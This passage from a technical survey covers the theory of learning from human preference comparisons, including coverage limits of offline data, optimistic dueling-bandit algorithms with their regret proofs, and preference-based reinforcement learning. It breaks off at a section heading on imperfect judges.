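Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show how many comparisons a fixed data set may need to recover the whole target policy π_β, not just its top answer. They describe coverage by a number C, which is large when the features of answers vary much less under the policy that supplied the data than under the target. If all the compared answers come from the reference policy, every offline method needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case to estimate the target policy's weights to within ε. C can grow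 exponentially with the reward range divided by the KL weight β, because the reference policy may almost never give the answers that people would need to compare.

A learner that collects new comparisons of its own answers can do better. After a first batch of about C comparisons, the policy is closer to the target, so its next answers are more informative. According to Kim and colleagues, DPO with repeated fresh batches needs about C·log(1/ε) comparisons in total. This rate can hold only while poor coverage is the main obstacle, because each choice carries limited information and no method can reach an accuracy of ε with fewer than about 1/ε² comparisons. Fresh data removes the factor of C that would otherwise multiply 1/ε².

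Kim and colleagues also describe a way to get part of this gain without waiting for the policy to improve. They choose informative pairs before training starts, using only the features of the answers. When these pairs are included, the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on C, and DPO needs only two rounds of data.

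## The case for optimism in bandits that learn from comparisons

Pessimism is sensible when no more data will come, but it can make a learner miss a good option forever. Suppose the barely compared feature in the kettle example were a citric acid recipe, worth +1, instead of the wire brush. The learner would still have only one comparison involving it, so a pessimistic learner would avoid the recipe and lose 1 on every later question about kettles.

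A learner that can ask for new comparisons can test an uncertain option by showing it to some users. The standard way to decide what to show is optimism, which means treating each uncertain option as if it were as good as the data allow. This leads the learner to try options that may prove valuable, and if one is bad, a few comparisons reveal this and the learner stops showing it. Regret proofs for optimistic learners rely on the fact that the learner can lose much in a round only if it was very uncertain, in which case it also learns a lot from that round.

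### A fixed list of options

The simplest problem has K options and no prompts. Suppose answer A beats each of the other four kettle answers 60% of the time. A learner without optimism compares every pair once and from then on shows the two answers with the highest win rates. With probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, A loses all four of its comparisons. Every other answer then has at least one win, so A stays in last place and the learner never shows it again. Regret then grows by 0.1, in units of win probability, in every later round. The learner's average regret therefore grows in proportion to T, at a rate of at least about 0.0026 per round.

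Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims posed the dueling bandit problem in 2009 for search engines, which can mix the results of two ranking methods into one list and see whose links people click. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, report that their algorithm, which adjusts its settings by a kind of gradient ascent, has regret of order T^(3/4) under convexity assumptions. For K options, Yue and three colleagues achieved far lower regret in 2012 with the interleaved filter, which compares a reference option with all the others, drops those that clearly lose, and adopts a new reference when some option clearly beats the old one. Its regret is at most a constant times K log T/Δ, where Δ is the smallest margin by which the best option's probability of beating a rival exceeds one half.

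This guarantee requires the learner to know T in advance. It also assumes that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c at least as often as in either of those contests. The Bradley–Terry model implies this, but Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, found that data on search rankings violated it. Their algorithm needs neither assumption, only that some option beats every other more than half the time (a Condorcet winner). For each pair, it computes an optimistic win probability

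U(a, b) = (wins of a over b)/n + √(α ln t / n),

where n is the number of comparisons of a with b so far, t is the current round and α sets the degree of optimism. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner picks a champion at random from the options whose optimistic win probability is at least ½ against every rival.
2. It picks as challenger the option with the highest optimistic probability of beating the champion. The champion can be its own challenger, with probability ½.

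With α = 1 in round 10,000, an option that has won 40 of 100 comparisons against some rival has an optimistic win probability of 0.70 and can still be champion. If it has won 400 of 1,000, its optimistic win probability is 0.496, which rules it out. An option that has lost its only comparison can still be champion, so the bad start that ruined answer A above does no lasting harm here.

The proof shows that two inferior options can't meet very often. Suppose i is the champion, j is the challenger, and the best option beats i with probability ½ + Δ_i. Since i qualified as champion, the data still allow it to win at least half its contests with j. And since the learner chose j over the best option as challenger, the optimistic probability that j beats i is at least ½ + Δ_i. The confidence interval for this pair must therefore be at least Δ_i wide. Its width is 2√(α ln t / n), so the pair can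 meet in this way only while

n ≤ 4α ln t / Δ_i².

If the best option beats both i and j 60% of the time and α = 1, this allows about 5,500 comparisons between i and j in the first million rounds. The algorithm also doesn't compare an inferior option with itself, because the best option looks like a stronger challenger.

The argument depends on all the confidence intervals being correct, which the theorem guarantees with high probability only after an initial period. With α = 1, five options and a 5% chance of failure, this period lasts 1,500 rounds. Zoghi and colleagues ran their experiments with α = 0.51, which would make the period last more than 10^200 rounds. Even so, when choosing among 16, 32 or 64 ranking methods using simulated clicks, the algorithm had 5 to 10 times less regret than a strong earlier method that compares random pairs and drops clear losers.

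Adding up the losses over all pairs gives regret of order K² log T when the margins are fixed. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) reports a sharper bound for the algorithm, of order K log T, and cites proofs that no algorithm can improve on this order. The bound grows as Δ shrinks, but a learner that always shows options trailing by Δ loses only ΔT. The worst case is therefore when ΔT equals K log T/Δ, which gives regret of about √(KT log T) and explains the √T rate for unrestricted problems.

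### The √T proof for linear rewards

A bound that grows with the number of options, K, is useless when the options are all the texts a language model could write. Features solve this problem because the learner can use a vote on one pair to learn about others. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) also assumes linear rewards. The reward of answer a to the current prompt is θ·φ(a), where θ and φ(a) each have length at most 1. In each round the learner sees the features of K answers and picks two.

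Saha's simpler algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair, starts with some random comparisons. In each later round, it fits θ by maximum likelihood, lists the answers that could still be the best, and shows the two whose reward gap is most uncertain. The appendix to *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* gives the full regret proof, which has five steps.

**Feature differences.** If the learner shows a_t and b_t in round t, the vote depends only on u_t = φ(a_t) − φ(b_t). Everything it has learned about θ therefore comes from these differences, which it adds up in the matrix V_t = Σ u_s u_sᵀ over all earlier rounds s. The width of a pair is

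w_t(a, b) = √((φ(a) − φ(b))ᵀ V_t⁻¹ (φ(a) − φ(b))).

The width is 1/√n for a pair that differs in only one feature, if n earlier comparisons varied that feature alone and none varied it together with other features.

**The confidence ellipsoid.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ* stay within a distance β of the fit θ̂_t in every round:

√((θ̂_t − θ*)ᵀ V_t (θ̂_t − θ*)) ≤ β, with β = (κ/2)·√((d/2)·log(1 + 2T/d) + log(1/δ)).

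The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid, which is narrow in directions with many comparisons and long in directions with few. The bound resembles the one for fixed data, but here the comparisons are not independent, because the learner chooses each pair after seeing earlier votes. The proof only needs each vote, given everything before it, to differ from its probability by noise with mean zero. The dependence makes the bound larger by a factor of about √(log T). The ellipsoid also limits the error in any reward gap, since by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the fitted gap between a and b is within β·w_t(a, b) of the true one.

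**Regret in one round.** The learner counts a as a plausible winner if, for every other answer b,

θ̂_t·(φ(a) − φ(b)) + β·w_t(a, b) ≥ 0.

If θ* lies in the ellipsoid, the best answer a_best passes this test. Any other answer a that passes trails a_best by at most β·w_t(a_best, a) according to the fit, and the fit may be wrong by up to the same amount, so the true gap is at most 2β·w_t(a_best, a). The learner shows the widest pair of plausible winners, whose width we call w_t. Since a_best and a are both plausible winners, w_t(a_best, a) is at most w_t. Each answer shown therefore falls short of a_best by at most 2βw_t, and so does the average of the two.

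**The sum of squared widths.** Each comparison makes V_t larger in the direction of u_t, and its determinant grows by exactly the factor 1 + w_t². If the initial comparisons make every width at most 1, then w_t² ≤ 2 log(1 + w_t²), so the sum of all the squared widths is at most twice the total growth in the logarithm of the determinant. That logarithm can't grow by more than about d log(T/d), because V_t has d eigenvalues and their sum grows by at most 4 per round. Hence

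Σ w_t² ≤ 2d·log(T/d), approximately.

A learner can be very uncertain about the pairs it shows, but only in a limited number of rounds.

**Cauchy–Schwarz again.** The sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. The widths therefore add up to at most about √(2dT log(T/d)), and multiplying by 2β gives

regret ≤ 2β·√(2dT log(T/d)), which is about κd√T·log T.

One factor of √d comes from the size of the ellipsoid and the other from the number of directions to explore.

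With d = 10, d√T is 1,000 at T = 10,000 and 10,000 at T = 1,000,000, so the loss per round falls tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01. The complete bound is much larger. For δ = 0.01, and leaving out the initial comparisons, it is 7.7κ times d√T at 10,000 rounds and 12.3κ times d√T at 1,000,000, so the guaranteed loss per round falls about sixfold. Since κ is at least 4, the bound for a million rounds is at least about 490,000. That is about half a unit per round, when the most any learner could lose is 2 per round, so the theorem shows how regret grows but is a poor guide to its size.

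### The lower bound and the remaining gap

Saha proves that no learner can guarantee regret below the order of √(dT), by showing that comparisons are no easier to learn from than numerical rewards. Any dueling learner can be run on a linear bandit with numerical rewards and Gumbel noise by trying both options it chooses and reporting which gave the higher reward. Because the noise is Gumbel, the winner follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A dueling learner with regret below this order would therefore also violate the lower bound of the same order already known for the numerical problem.

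Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) show in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* that worst-case regret still grows at least as fast as √(dT) when only the better of the two answers counts (weak regret). In their hardest problems, the learner has to discover the sign of each feature's weight. The weights are so small, about 1/√T, that T comparisons don't settle the signs, yet a wrong sign in every round adds up to a loss of order √T. When each feature can be as large as 1, instead of the whole list having length at most 1, the lower bound rises to order d√T. The constant in their proof is below one millionth, so the lower bound, like the upper one, is useful only for describing how regret grows.

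Under Saha's limits on length, the upper and lower bounds for Maximum-Informative-Pair differ by √d, κ and logarithmic factors. Saha's second algorithm removes the √d but adds a factor of √(log K). The √d arises because the ellipsoid has to control the error in every direction at once. With only K answers in each round, controlling the errors for those answers is enough, but the simple proof needs independent votes. The algorithm therefore sorts its comparisons into about log T batches so that the choice of pairs within a batch doesn't depend on the votes in that batch. It fits each batch separately and drops answers whose estimated reward is clearly too low.

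For d = 10 and a million rounds, √(dT) is 3,162, while d√T is 10,000. But if K grows exponentially with d, √(log K) grows as fast as √d and the advantage disappears. Both of Saha's upper bounds still contain the factor κ. The lower bounds don't establish whether κ is necessary, because the hard problems that Bengs and colleagues use have nearly equal rewards. Saha also proves that √(dT) remains a lower bound when people pick the best of more than two answers.

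### Choosing both answers

Choosing two answers to compare is harder than making two separate choices, because the comparison also has to be informative. Showing the best answer beside itself brings average regret to zero, but Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* that the vote on an identical pair is a coin toss that changes neither V_t nor the fitted weights. A learner that starts pairing the answer it currently ranks highest with itself too soon may incur only a little regret each round, but it will never find out that a better answer exists.

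An ordinary bandit algorithm could treat each pair as a single option and a win for the first answer as its reward. Saha notes that the algorithm would then converge on the best answer paired with the worst, since this pair produces the most wins, and its average regret would grow in proportion to T. Showing the most uncertain pair without restriction isn't safe either, because the learner could keep returning to answers that earlier comparisons have already shown to be bad.

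Maximum-Informative-Pair avoids all this by restricting the choice to plausible winners. In the original kettle example, 999 of the 1,000 comparisons concerned the quantities. Pairs that differ in the wire brush have a width of about 1, against 0.03 for pairs that differ only in the quantities, so the learner shows a pair such as answers 2 and 4. After about 20 such comparisons, an ordinary 95% interval would usually rule out that the brush is harmless. Each comparison adds 0.55 to regret on average, for a total of about 11. A learner that relied on the original fit had a 27% chance of losing 1 per round indefinitely. The theoretical ellipsoid is wider than an ordinary interval, so an algorithm that used it would incur more regret from exploration.

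Many other algorithms pick a leader first and then a challenger. In the simplest version, the leader a is the answer with the highest fitted reward, and the challenger b is the answer that maximizes

θ̂_t·(φ(b) − φ(a)) + β·w_t(a, b).

An answer can become the challenger because its fitted reward is high or because its reward is very uncertain. The regret proof is even shorter than the earlier one. The best answer's true lead over a is at most its optimistic lead over a, which is at most b's optimistic lead over a. Since b's fitted reward is no higher than a's, this is at most βw_t, where w_t is the width of the pair (a, b). Adding the largest amount by which a could truly beat b to b's optimistic lead shows that b trails the best answer by at most 2βw_t. The average loss is therefore at most 1.5βw_t, and the last two steps of the earlier proof again give κd√T·log T. Once no answer has a positive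 optimistic lead over the leader, the leader becomes its own challenger and exploration stops.

Bengs and colleagues use a variant called CoLSTIM, which adds random noise to the fitted rewards before choosing the leader, an idea related to Thompson sampling. Their theory allows the noise to be arbitrarily small, because the choice of challenger already provides enough exploration. The regret bound is of order d√T·log T, and it improves to √(dT)·log T if the comparisons cover all directions well enough.

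Choosing a leader first also saves computation. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) points out that its algorithms check only K − 1 pairs per round, whereas a search over all pairs checks on the order of K². With 50 answers, that is 49 pairs instead of 1,225. In the simulations by Bengs and colleagues, CoLSTIM spent about 7 seconds choosing pairs in a run, compared with about 160 seconds for Maximum-Informative-Pair.

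Experiments conflict on which rule has lower regret. With 10 features and 50 answers, Saha found that Maximum-Informative-Pair beat every method it was tested against from other papers, including relative upper confidence bound, which ignores features. On problems of the same size, Bengs and colleagues found that it was only slightly better than choosing pairs at random, while CoLSTIM did much better. They had to choose the settings for Maximum-Informative-Pair because Saha had not reported them, so its poor result may partly reflect those settings. Both rules have regret bounds of the same order, so the proofs don't show which is better. Still, a rule that always shows the plausible pair with the most uncertain comparison adds regret to gain information even when that information isn't needed. Using a leader limits this regret by keeping one good answer in every comparison.

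### Beyond linear rewards

Optimism needs only a set of reward functions that fit the data, and the set doesn't have to be an ellipsoid. Ben Yahmed and colleagues keep every function in a given class whose log-likelihood is within a margin of the best fit. The margin grows with the logarithm of N, the number of functions in the class. For an infinite class, N is the number of functions needed to approximate all the others. The uncertainty about a pair of answers is the most that any two functions in the set disagree about the difference in reward between them. Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose both answers together, using an exploration bonus that is zero when the answers are identical. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead choose a greedy leader and an optimistic challenger.

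The proof then needs a replacement for the step that bounds the squared widths. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy supplied one in 2013 with the eluder dimension, which measures how many times a class of functions can still surprise a learner who has fitted all past data. Fix a tolerance ε. A new pair can be a surprise if two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier pairs, with squared differences that add up to at most ε², and yet differ by more than ε on the new pair. The eluder dimension at ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair can be a surprise, at ε or at some fixed larger tolerance. Apart from κ and logarithmic factors, regret is then at most about

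√(eluder dimension × log N × T).

For linear rewards with d features, the eluder dimension and log N are both about d, which gives d√T again.

A class can be small and still have a huge eluder dimension. Suppose one answer among a million has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. The class contains a million functions, so log N is only 13.8. But a comparison that leaves out the good answer can rule out at most the two answers shown, so the learner may need hundreds of thousands of comparisons to find it. The eluder dimension is of order one million. A neural network that can represent all these functions has an eluder dimension at least as large, so this theory is of little use for unrestricted networks. *Neural Dueling Bandits* avoids this problem by studying very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. Its bound replaces d with an effective dimension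 that depends on the data.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues explain that the usual eluder dimension can itself grow with κ when the link function is logistic, so a larger class of rewards doesn't remove that factor.

### Exploring without a confidence set

Searching through all reward functions that fit the data is often impossible in practice. Saha and Krishnamurthy avoid this with MinMaxDB, which explores at random and never builds a confidence set. It needs only a regression method that predicts the outcome of each comparison and whose squared error over time is close to that of the best function in the class. From the predictions, the algorithm forms a table Y, where Y(a, b) is the predicted probability that a beats b minus the probability that b beats a. It then finds probabilities p for the K answers such that, for every answer a,

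Σ_b Y(a, b)·p(b) + 2/(γ·p(a)) ≤ 5K/γ,

and draws both answers independently from p. The number γ sets the balance between exploration and exploitation.

Let D(a) be the predicted margin by which a loses to a random draw from p. The condition is equivalent to p(a) ≥ 2/(5K + γD(a)). With five answers and γ = 1,000, an answer predicted to do as well as a random draw gets a probability of at least 8%. An answer predicted to lose 60% of its contests with such draws has D = 0.2 and gets at least 0.9%. Answers that seem bad are therefore chosen rarely, but their probability never falls to zero. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that such probabilities always exist and that a computer can find them quickly.

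MinMaxDB's regret is at most of order √(K·T·R), where K is the number of answers per prompt and R is the regression method's excess squared error over T rounds. For a finite class of N functions, R is about log N. For win margins that are linear in d features, R is about d log(T/d), so the bound is about √(dKT), ignoring the logarithm. This is lower than d√T when K is less than d and higher when K is greater. MinMaxDB is therefore attractive for choosing among a few candidates, but not among all possible texts.

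Saha and Krishnamurthy measure regret by how often the best reply to the learner's random choices would win, so their guarantee holds even without a hidden reward, provided that the class contains the true win probabilities. The guarantee also has no factor κ, because the method works with win probabilities. For contextual dueling bandits without a specific reward model, earlier algorithms with the optimal √T rate had no known efficient implementation, and the efficient one had regret of order T^(2/3). At a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. MinMaxDB is efficient and achieves the √T rate, but unlike the earlier algorithms, it requires the class to contain the true win probabilities.

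### Continuous choices, late votes and safety

*Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) extends these methods to a setting closer to practice, in which options vary continuously, as the settings of a recommendation system do. It assumes only that similar options have similar rewards. Votes from different regions are hard to compare if the opponents differ, so the algorithm tests all regions against the same reference option, drops poor regions and divides the others into smaller ones. Its regret is of order T^((z+1)/(z+2)), where z measures how quickly the number of small regions needed to cover the near-best options grows as the regions shrink. This is √T for z = 0 and T^(3/4) for z = 2. When win probability rises linearly with the reward gap, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

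Votes may also arrive late or not at all. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, assume that a vote arrives within M rounds with a known probability ρ and otherwise counts as lost. They weight the votes that arrive by 1/ρ and combine a greedy leader with an optimistic challenger. Their regret bound is M/ρ times the usual κd√T. With M = 100 and ρ = 0.8, it is 125 times the usual bound.

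Exploration can also annoy users by showing them two poor answers whose comparison is informative. Deb and colleagues add up the quality of the better answer in each pair and require the total to be at least 1 − α times the total for a trusted existing system, where an answer's quality is its probability of beating the best one available. When their algorithm can't be sure of meeting this requirement, it shows the trusted system's answer. An ordinary safe bandit would show only that answer, but comparing an answer with itself provides no information, so the algorithm pairs it with the plausible winner whose comparison with it is most informative. For linear rewards, the requirement adds a term that does not grow with T to the usual regret bound of about κd√T. In simulations, the algorithm always met the requirement, whereas the version without this safeguard violated it in early rounds in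 nearly all settings.

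## The case for optimism over sequences of decisions

In a conversation or a robot's task, people often judge the whole sequence of choices only at the end. The usual model is a Markov decision process with episodes of H steps. Each episode produces a trajectory τ, the list of states visited and actions taken. In each round the learner runs two policies, and a person says which trajectory is better. The Bradley–Terry model applies as before, and the reward r(τ) of a trajectory is usually the sum of the hidden rewards for its H steps.

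Learning is harder here than in a dueling bandit, because the learner gets a single bit for 2H actions and has to work out which of them mattered. It also chooses only the policies, and the states that follow are partly random, often with unknown probabilities. The reward range grows too. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two episodes can differ by as much as H, which makes κ about e^H.

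### Which step earned the vote

Suppose a chatbot helps users descale a kettle in three turns and has two possible replies, A and B, at each turn. Let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ be the extra reward that A earns over B at the three turns. Only the choice at the second turn affects the reward, so the true values are (0, 1, 0). Assume for now that the chatbot's replies don't affect what users write next.

A user compares the conversation AAA with BBB and prefers AAA. The probability of this vote is σ(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃), or 73%. But it would also be 73% if (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) were (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) or (2, −3, 2). So the vote can't show which turn mattered, and more votes on the same pair would only measure the sum more precisely.

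Votes on different pairs can separate the turns. Comparing AAA with BAA measures θ₁ alone, and similar pairs measure the other two. For a standard error of 0.2, this takes about 100 votes for each turn that makes no difference and 127 for the second turn, or 327 in all. It is more efficient to vary all three turns in every comparison:

| First conversation | Second conversation | Reward gap | Chance that the first wins |
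|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | BBB | θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ | 73% |
| ABB | BAA | θ₁ − θ₂ − θ₃ | 27% |
| BAB | ABA | −θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₃ | 73% |
| BBA | AAB | −θ₁ − θ₂ + θ₃ | 27% |

Adding the first gap to the second gives 2θ₁, to the third gives 2θ₂, and to the fourth gives 2θ₃. Every vote now helps to measure every turn, so with 32 votes on each pair, or 128 votes and 256 conversations in total, the standard error of each of the three values is 0.2.

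### One state at a time

If the first reply drives a real user away, there is no third turn to compare. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses Bayesian inference to assign credit to individual steps, but its regret guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the first guarantee for a finite number of comparisons.

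Their approach resembles the first plan above, in which only one turn varies. It uses a simulator that can start an episode from any state, and it works backwards from the last step. In each state, a dueling bandit algorithm compares the actions. After the tested action, both episodes follow the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, so any systematic difference between them comes from that action. If every choice is within about ε/H of the best, the whole policy is within ε of the best. With S states and A actions, this takes about H²SA/ε² comparisons, assuming the same transitivity as the interleaved filter.

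Without a simulator, the learner first has to reach the state it wants to test. Xu and colleagues give it an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn a route. The learner tries a different action on each of two visits, then asks a person to compare what followed. This requires the same order of comparisons as before. A second version explores more efficiently but needs about HS²A/ε² comparisons. For S = 20 states, A = 4 actions, H = 5 steps and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first version needs 200,000 comparisons and the second 800,000, while the lower bound, SA/ε², is 8,000.

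These guarantees cover the final policy, not losses during learning. They also seem very conservative. With at most 160 episodes on simulated problems with 20 states and 5 steps, the algorithm did clearly better than two earlier methods, although that does not show that it came within 0.1 of the best policy.

The theory assumes that if one policy's expected reward exceeds another's by v, the better policy wins a comparison with probability at least ½ + C₀v, for some positive constant C₀. Xu and colleagues show why an assumption like this is necessary. If people always prefer the trajectory with the higher reward, a policy that earns 1 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest loses 90% of its comparisons with a policy that always earns 0.01, although its average reward is ten times as high. Noiseless preferences can also make three policies beat one another in a cycle.

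Noise helps here because it makes the share of votes depend on the size of the reward gap. Under Bradley–Terry, the first policy wins 52% of its comparisons. But if we multiply every reward by 100, it wins only 34%, although it still earns ten times as much as the second policy. So the Bradley–Terry model for trajectories doesn't guarantee the assumption about policies. That assumption always holds when the win margin is proportional to the reward gap.

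### Two plausible winners that disagree

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, avoid this problem by fitting the hidden reward and judging policies by expected reward rather than win rate. They describe each trajectory τ by a list of d known features, φ(τ), and assume that its reward is w·φ(τ) for unknown weights w. A feature can be a sum over the steps, as in the three-turn example, or it can record something about the whole trajectory, such as whether the chatbot gave a safety warning before the recipe. With a feature of the second kind, the best reply depends on what the chatbot has already written, so the learner has to consider policies that use the whole history.

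If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can compute the average features φ(π) of any policy π. The algorithm then applies the Maximum-Informative-Pair rule to policies instead of answers. It runs the two plausible winners whose difference in expected reward is most uncertain.

The width of a pair has the same form as in the bandit proof, with policies' average features in place of answers' features. But people vote on the trajectories that actually occurred, and two policies that differ greatly on average may still produce nearly identical trajectories, in which case the vote carries little information. The proof therefore uses two matrices. The first sums the differences in features between the observed trajectories and determines how accurate the fitted weights are. The second sums the expected differences and determines the widths. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with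 high probability, the second matrix is at most twice the first plus a term that grows only logarithmically with T. The information lost to chance is therefore limited, and a slightly larger ellipsoid compensates for it.

The rest of the proof follows the ellipsoid argument for bandits. Average dueling regret, measured in reward, is at most of order κd√T, ignoring logarithms and a smaller term that depends on the size of the features and weights. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, because the learner already knows how one state leads to the next. But the episode length H matters, because if the features are sums over steps, they can grow in proportion to H, and κ then grows exponentially.

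If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner estimates them by counting what happened after each action in each state. It gives each state-action pair an exploration bonus that shrinks like 1/√N after N visits. A policy's total bonus is the expected sum along its trajectories, computed with the estimated transitions. When the learner tests whether one policy could still beat another, it adds both policies' total bonuses to the first policy's optimistic lead. A policy can remain a candidate because its reward is uncertain or because it visits states where the effects of actions are uncertain. The learner runs the pair of policies with the greatest combined uncertainty about rewards and transitions.

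Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is then at most

κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)·S√(AdT).

For 20 states, 4 actions, 5 steps, 10 features and a reward range of 5, the three terms are about 1,500√T, 700√T and 1,400√T. The last two don't contain κ, because the learner sees the states directly and can learn the transitions without votes. As the reward range grows, the first term soon becomes much larger than the other two.

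This algorithm is impractical because it has to compare every policy with every other. Even this small example has about a trillion policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and far more that depend on the history. *Dueling RL* shows that the votes contain enough information to learn from, but not how a computer could use it in a reasonable time.

### General classes of preferences

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extends the same approach beyond linear features without assuming a hidden reward. It assumes that the win probability for two trajectories belongs to a known class of functions, that the transitions belong to another known class, and that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy. The minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists whenever policies can randomize.

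The learner again finds the plausible winners and runs the most uncertain pair, the one on which the functions that fit the data disagree most. A standard method for learning the transitions fits them to predict the value of the next state, meaning the reward still to come, but here the rewards are hidden. Chen and colleagues instead consider all possible ways of assigning values to states and, for each state and action, use the one on which the plausible transition models disagree most.

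Regret in win probability is of order √T, multiplied by factors that depend on the eluder dimensions and sizes of the two classes. If win probabilities are linear in d_T features and transitions are linear in d_P features, the bound is d_P√(HT) + d_T√T, ignoring logarithms. In this linear case, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of (d_P + d_T)√T, which leaves a gap of a factor of √H.

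The bound for linear win probabilities has no factor κ, but it doesn't cover the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the eluder dimension can be of order dκ², so the regret bound again grows in proportion to κ.

The choice of regret also affects which policy the learner prefers. When the rewards in the earlier example are 100 times as large, the steady policy wins 66% of its comparisons with the one that earns ten times as much on average, so a learner that minimizes regret in win probability would choose it. The algorithm is also too slow to run in general, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

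### Turning votes back into rewards

All these algorithms were designed specifically for preferences. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, argue that this is often unnecessary, because a small interface can convert votes into approximate rewards for an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface first runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a fixed standard of comparison. It also keeps a set of plausible reward functions. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface proceeds as follows:

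1. If all plausible reward functions nearly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀), it returns that value without asking anyone.
2. Otherwise it asks people to compare τ with τ₀ many times, and converts the share of votes for τ into a reward gap by inverting the link function.
3. It returns this gap and discards the reward functions that don't fit it.

Measuring every reward relative to τ₀ does no harm, since it shifts all rewards by the same amount. The interface needs people only when plausible reward functions disagree, and the eluder dimension d of the reward class limits how often that can happen. Each time, it needs about dκ²/g² votes, where g is the error in the rewards that the reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate. The total is therefore about

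κ²d²/g² comparisons,

ignoring logarithms. The number of episodes is the same as with ordinary rewards. By contrast, asking people about every episode would make their workload grow with the length of training. Learning the whole reward function in advance would require data from all the relevant states, and collecting them can be as hard as the original problem.

The reduction requires an algorithm that still finds a policy within ε of the best when every reward may be wrong by up to g. This condition is mild, since methods for problems with few states tolerate errors of about ε/H, and Wang and colleagues show how to make any standard algorithm robust to some degree. The true reward must also belong to the known class, and the link function must be known and have a positive slope everywhere on the reward range.

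The conditions on the link are necessary. Suppose one policy always produces a mediocre conversation, while another produces an excellent one 40% of the time and a terrible one 60% of the time. The second policy is better only if the gap in reward between excellent and mediocre is more than 1.5 times the gap between mediocre and terrible. If people always pick the better conversation, their votes show the order of the three but not the sizes of the gaps. If the link is unknown, the percentage of votes each conversation wins can't be converted into gaps. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify in both cases.

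How much harder preferences make the problem depends on whether we count episodes or comparisons. When people compare single steps in a problem with S states and A actions, d is about SA, and the interface needs about H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons. With 20 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, that is a million episodes and 16κ² million comparisons. Single-step rewards between 0 and 1 give a κ of about 5, so the number of comparisons is roughly 400 million. Preferences add nothing to the number of episodes, which helps if a robot has to perform them, but the guarantee on human labour is poor.

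The problem becomes far worse when people compare whole trajectories. With 10 steps, κ is about 22,000 and κ² is about 485 million. The κ² factor is a worst case, but even measuring one gap directly takes a number of votes proportional to κ, which is still large. The interface also has the same weakness as a star design with a terrible answer at its centre. Because τ₀ comes from a random policy, an improving learner soon beats it nearly every time, and the votes then provide little information.

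Wang and colleagues also adapt an existing optimistic algorithm directly. It chooses a policy, along with a reward function and transition model that fit the data, to maximize the predicted improvement over τ₀. Its regret, which doesn't count the quality of τ₀, is at most of order κH√(dT·log N) for a class of N reward functions, plus the usual term for learning the transitions. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to d, whereas with the interface it grows with d³ for the same kind of problem. It still includes the factor κ².

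### Smooth rewards and random bonuses

A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so a table of states can't describe them, and a short list of features may not capture the reward. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) assume that rewards and transitions vary smoothly, so that similar actions in similar states have similar results. They state this assumption precisely using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are.

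The optimistic widths used in *Dueling RL* are hard to use for planning. The width of a whole trajectory isn't the sum of the widths of its steps, because uncertainty about one step may cancel or reinforce uncertainty about another. To compute the bonus, the learner would have to know the complete trajectory before its first action, but the trajectory depends partly on chance. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore add a random function to the estimated reward, which varies more where the votes provide less information. This random bonus splits into one amount per step, so the learner can plan in the usual way. The learner uses a separate random function for each of the two policies and keeps an ordinary optimistic bonus for the transitions.

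The resulting algorithm, PROSTO, runs in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of episodes. It is the first for preferences in this setting whose average regret provably shrinks to zero for every kernel in the Matérn family, a standard choice for smooth functions. Apart from factors of κ, H and logarithms, its regret after T rounds is at most

T^(1 − p²/(2(p+1)(p+2))), with p = 2ν/m,

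where ν measures smoothness and m is the number of coordinates that describe a state and an action. For very smooth functions this approaches √T, where halving the average loss takes 4 times as many rounds. With ν = 2.5, it takes about 33 times as many for two coordinates and a billion times as many for ten. The guarantee is therefore useful only for very smooth problems or a handful of coordinates.

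### Several imperfect judges

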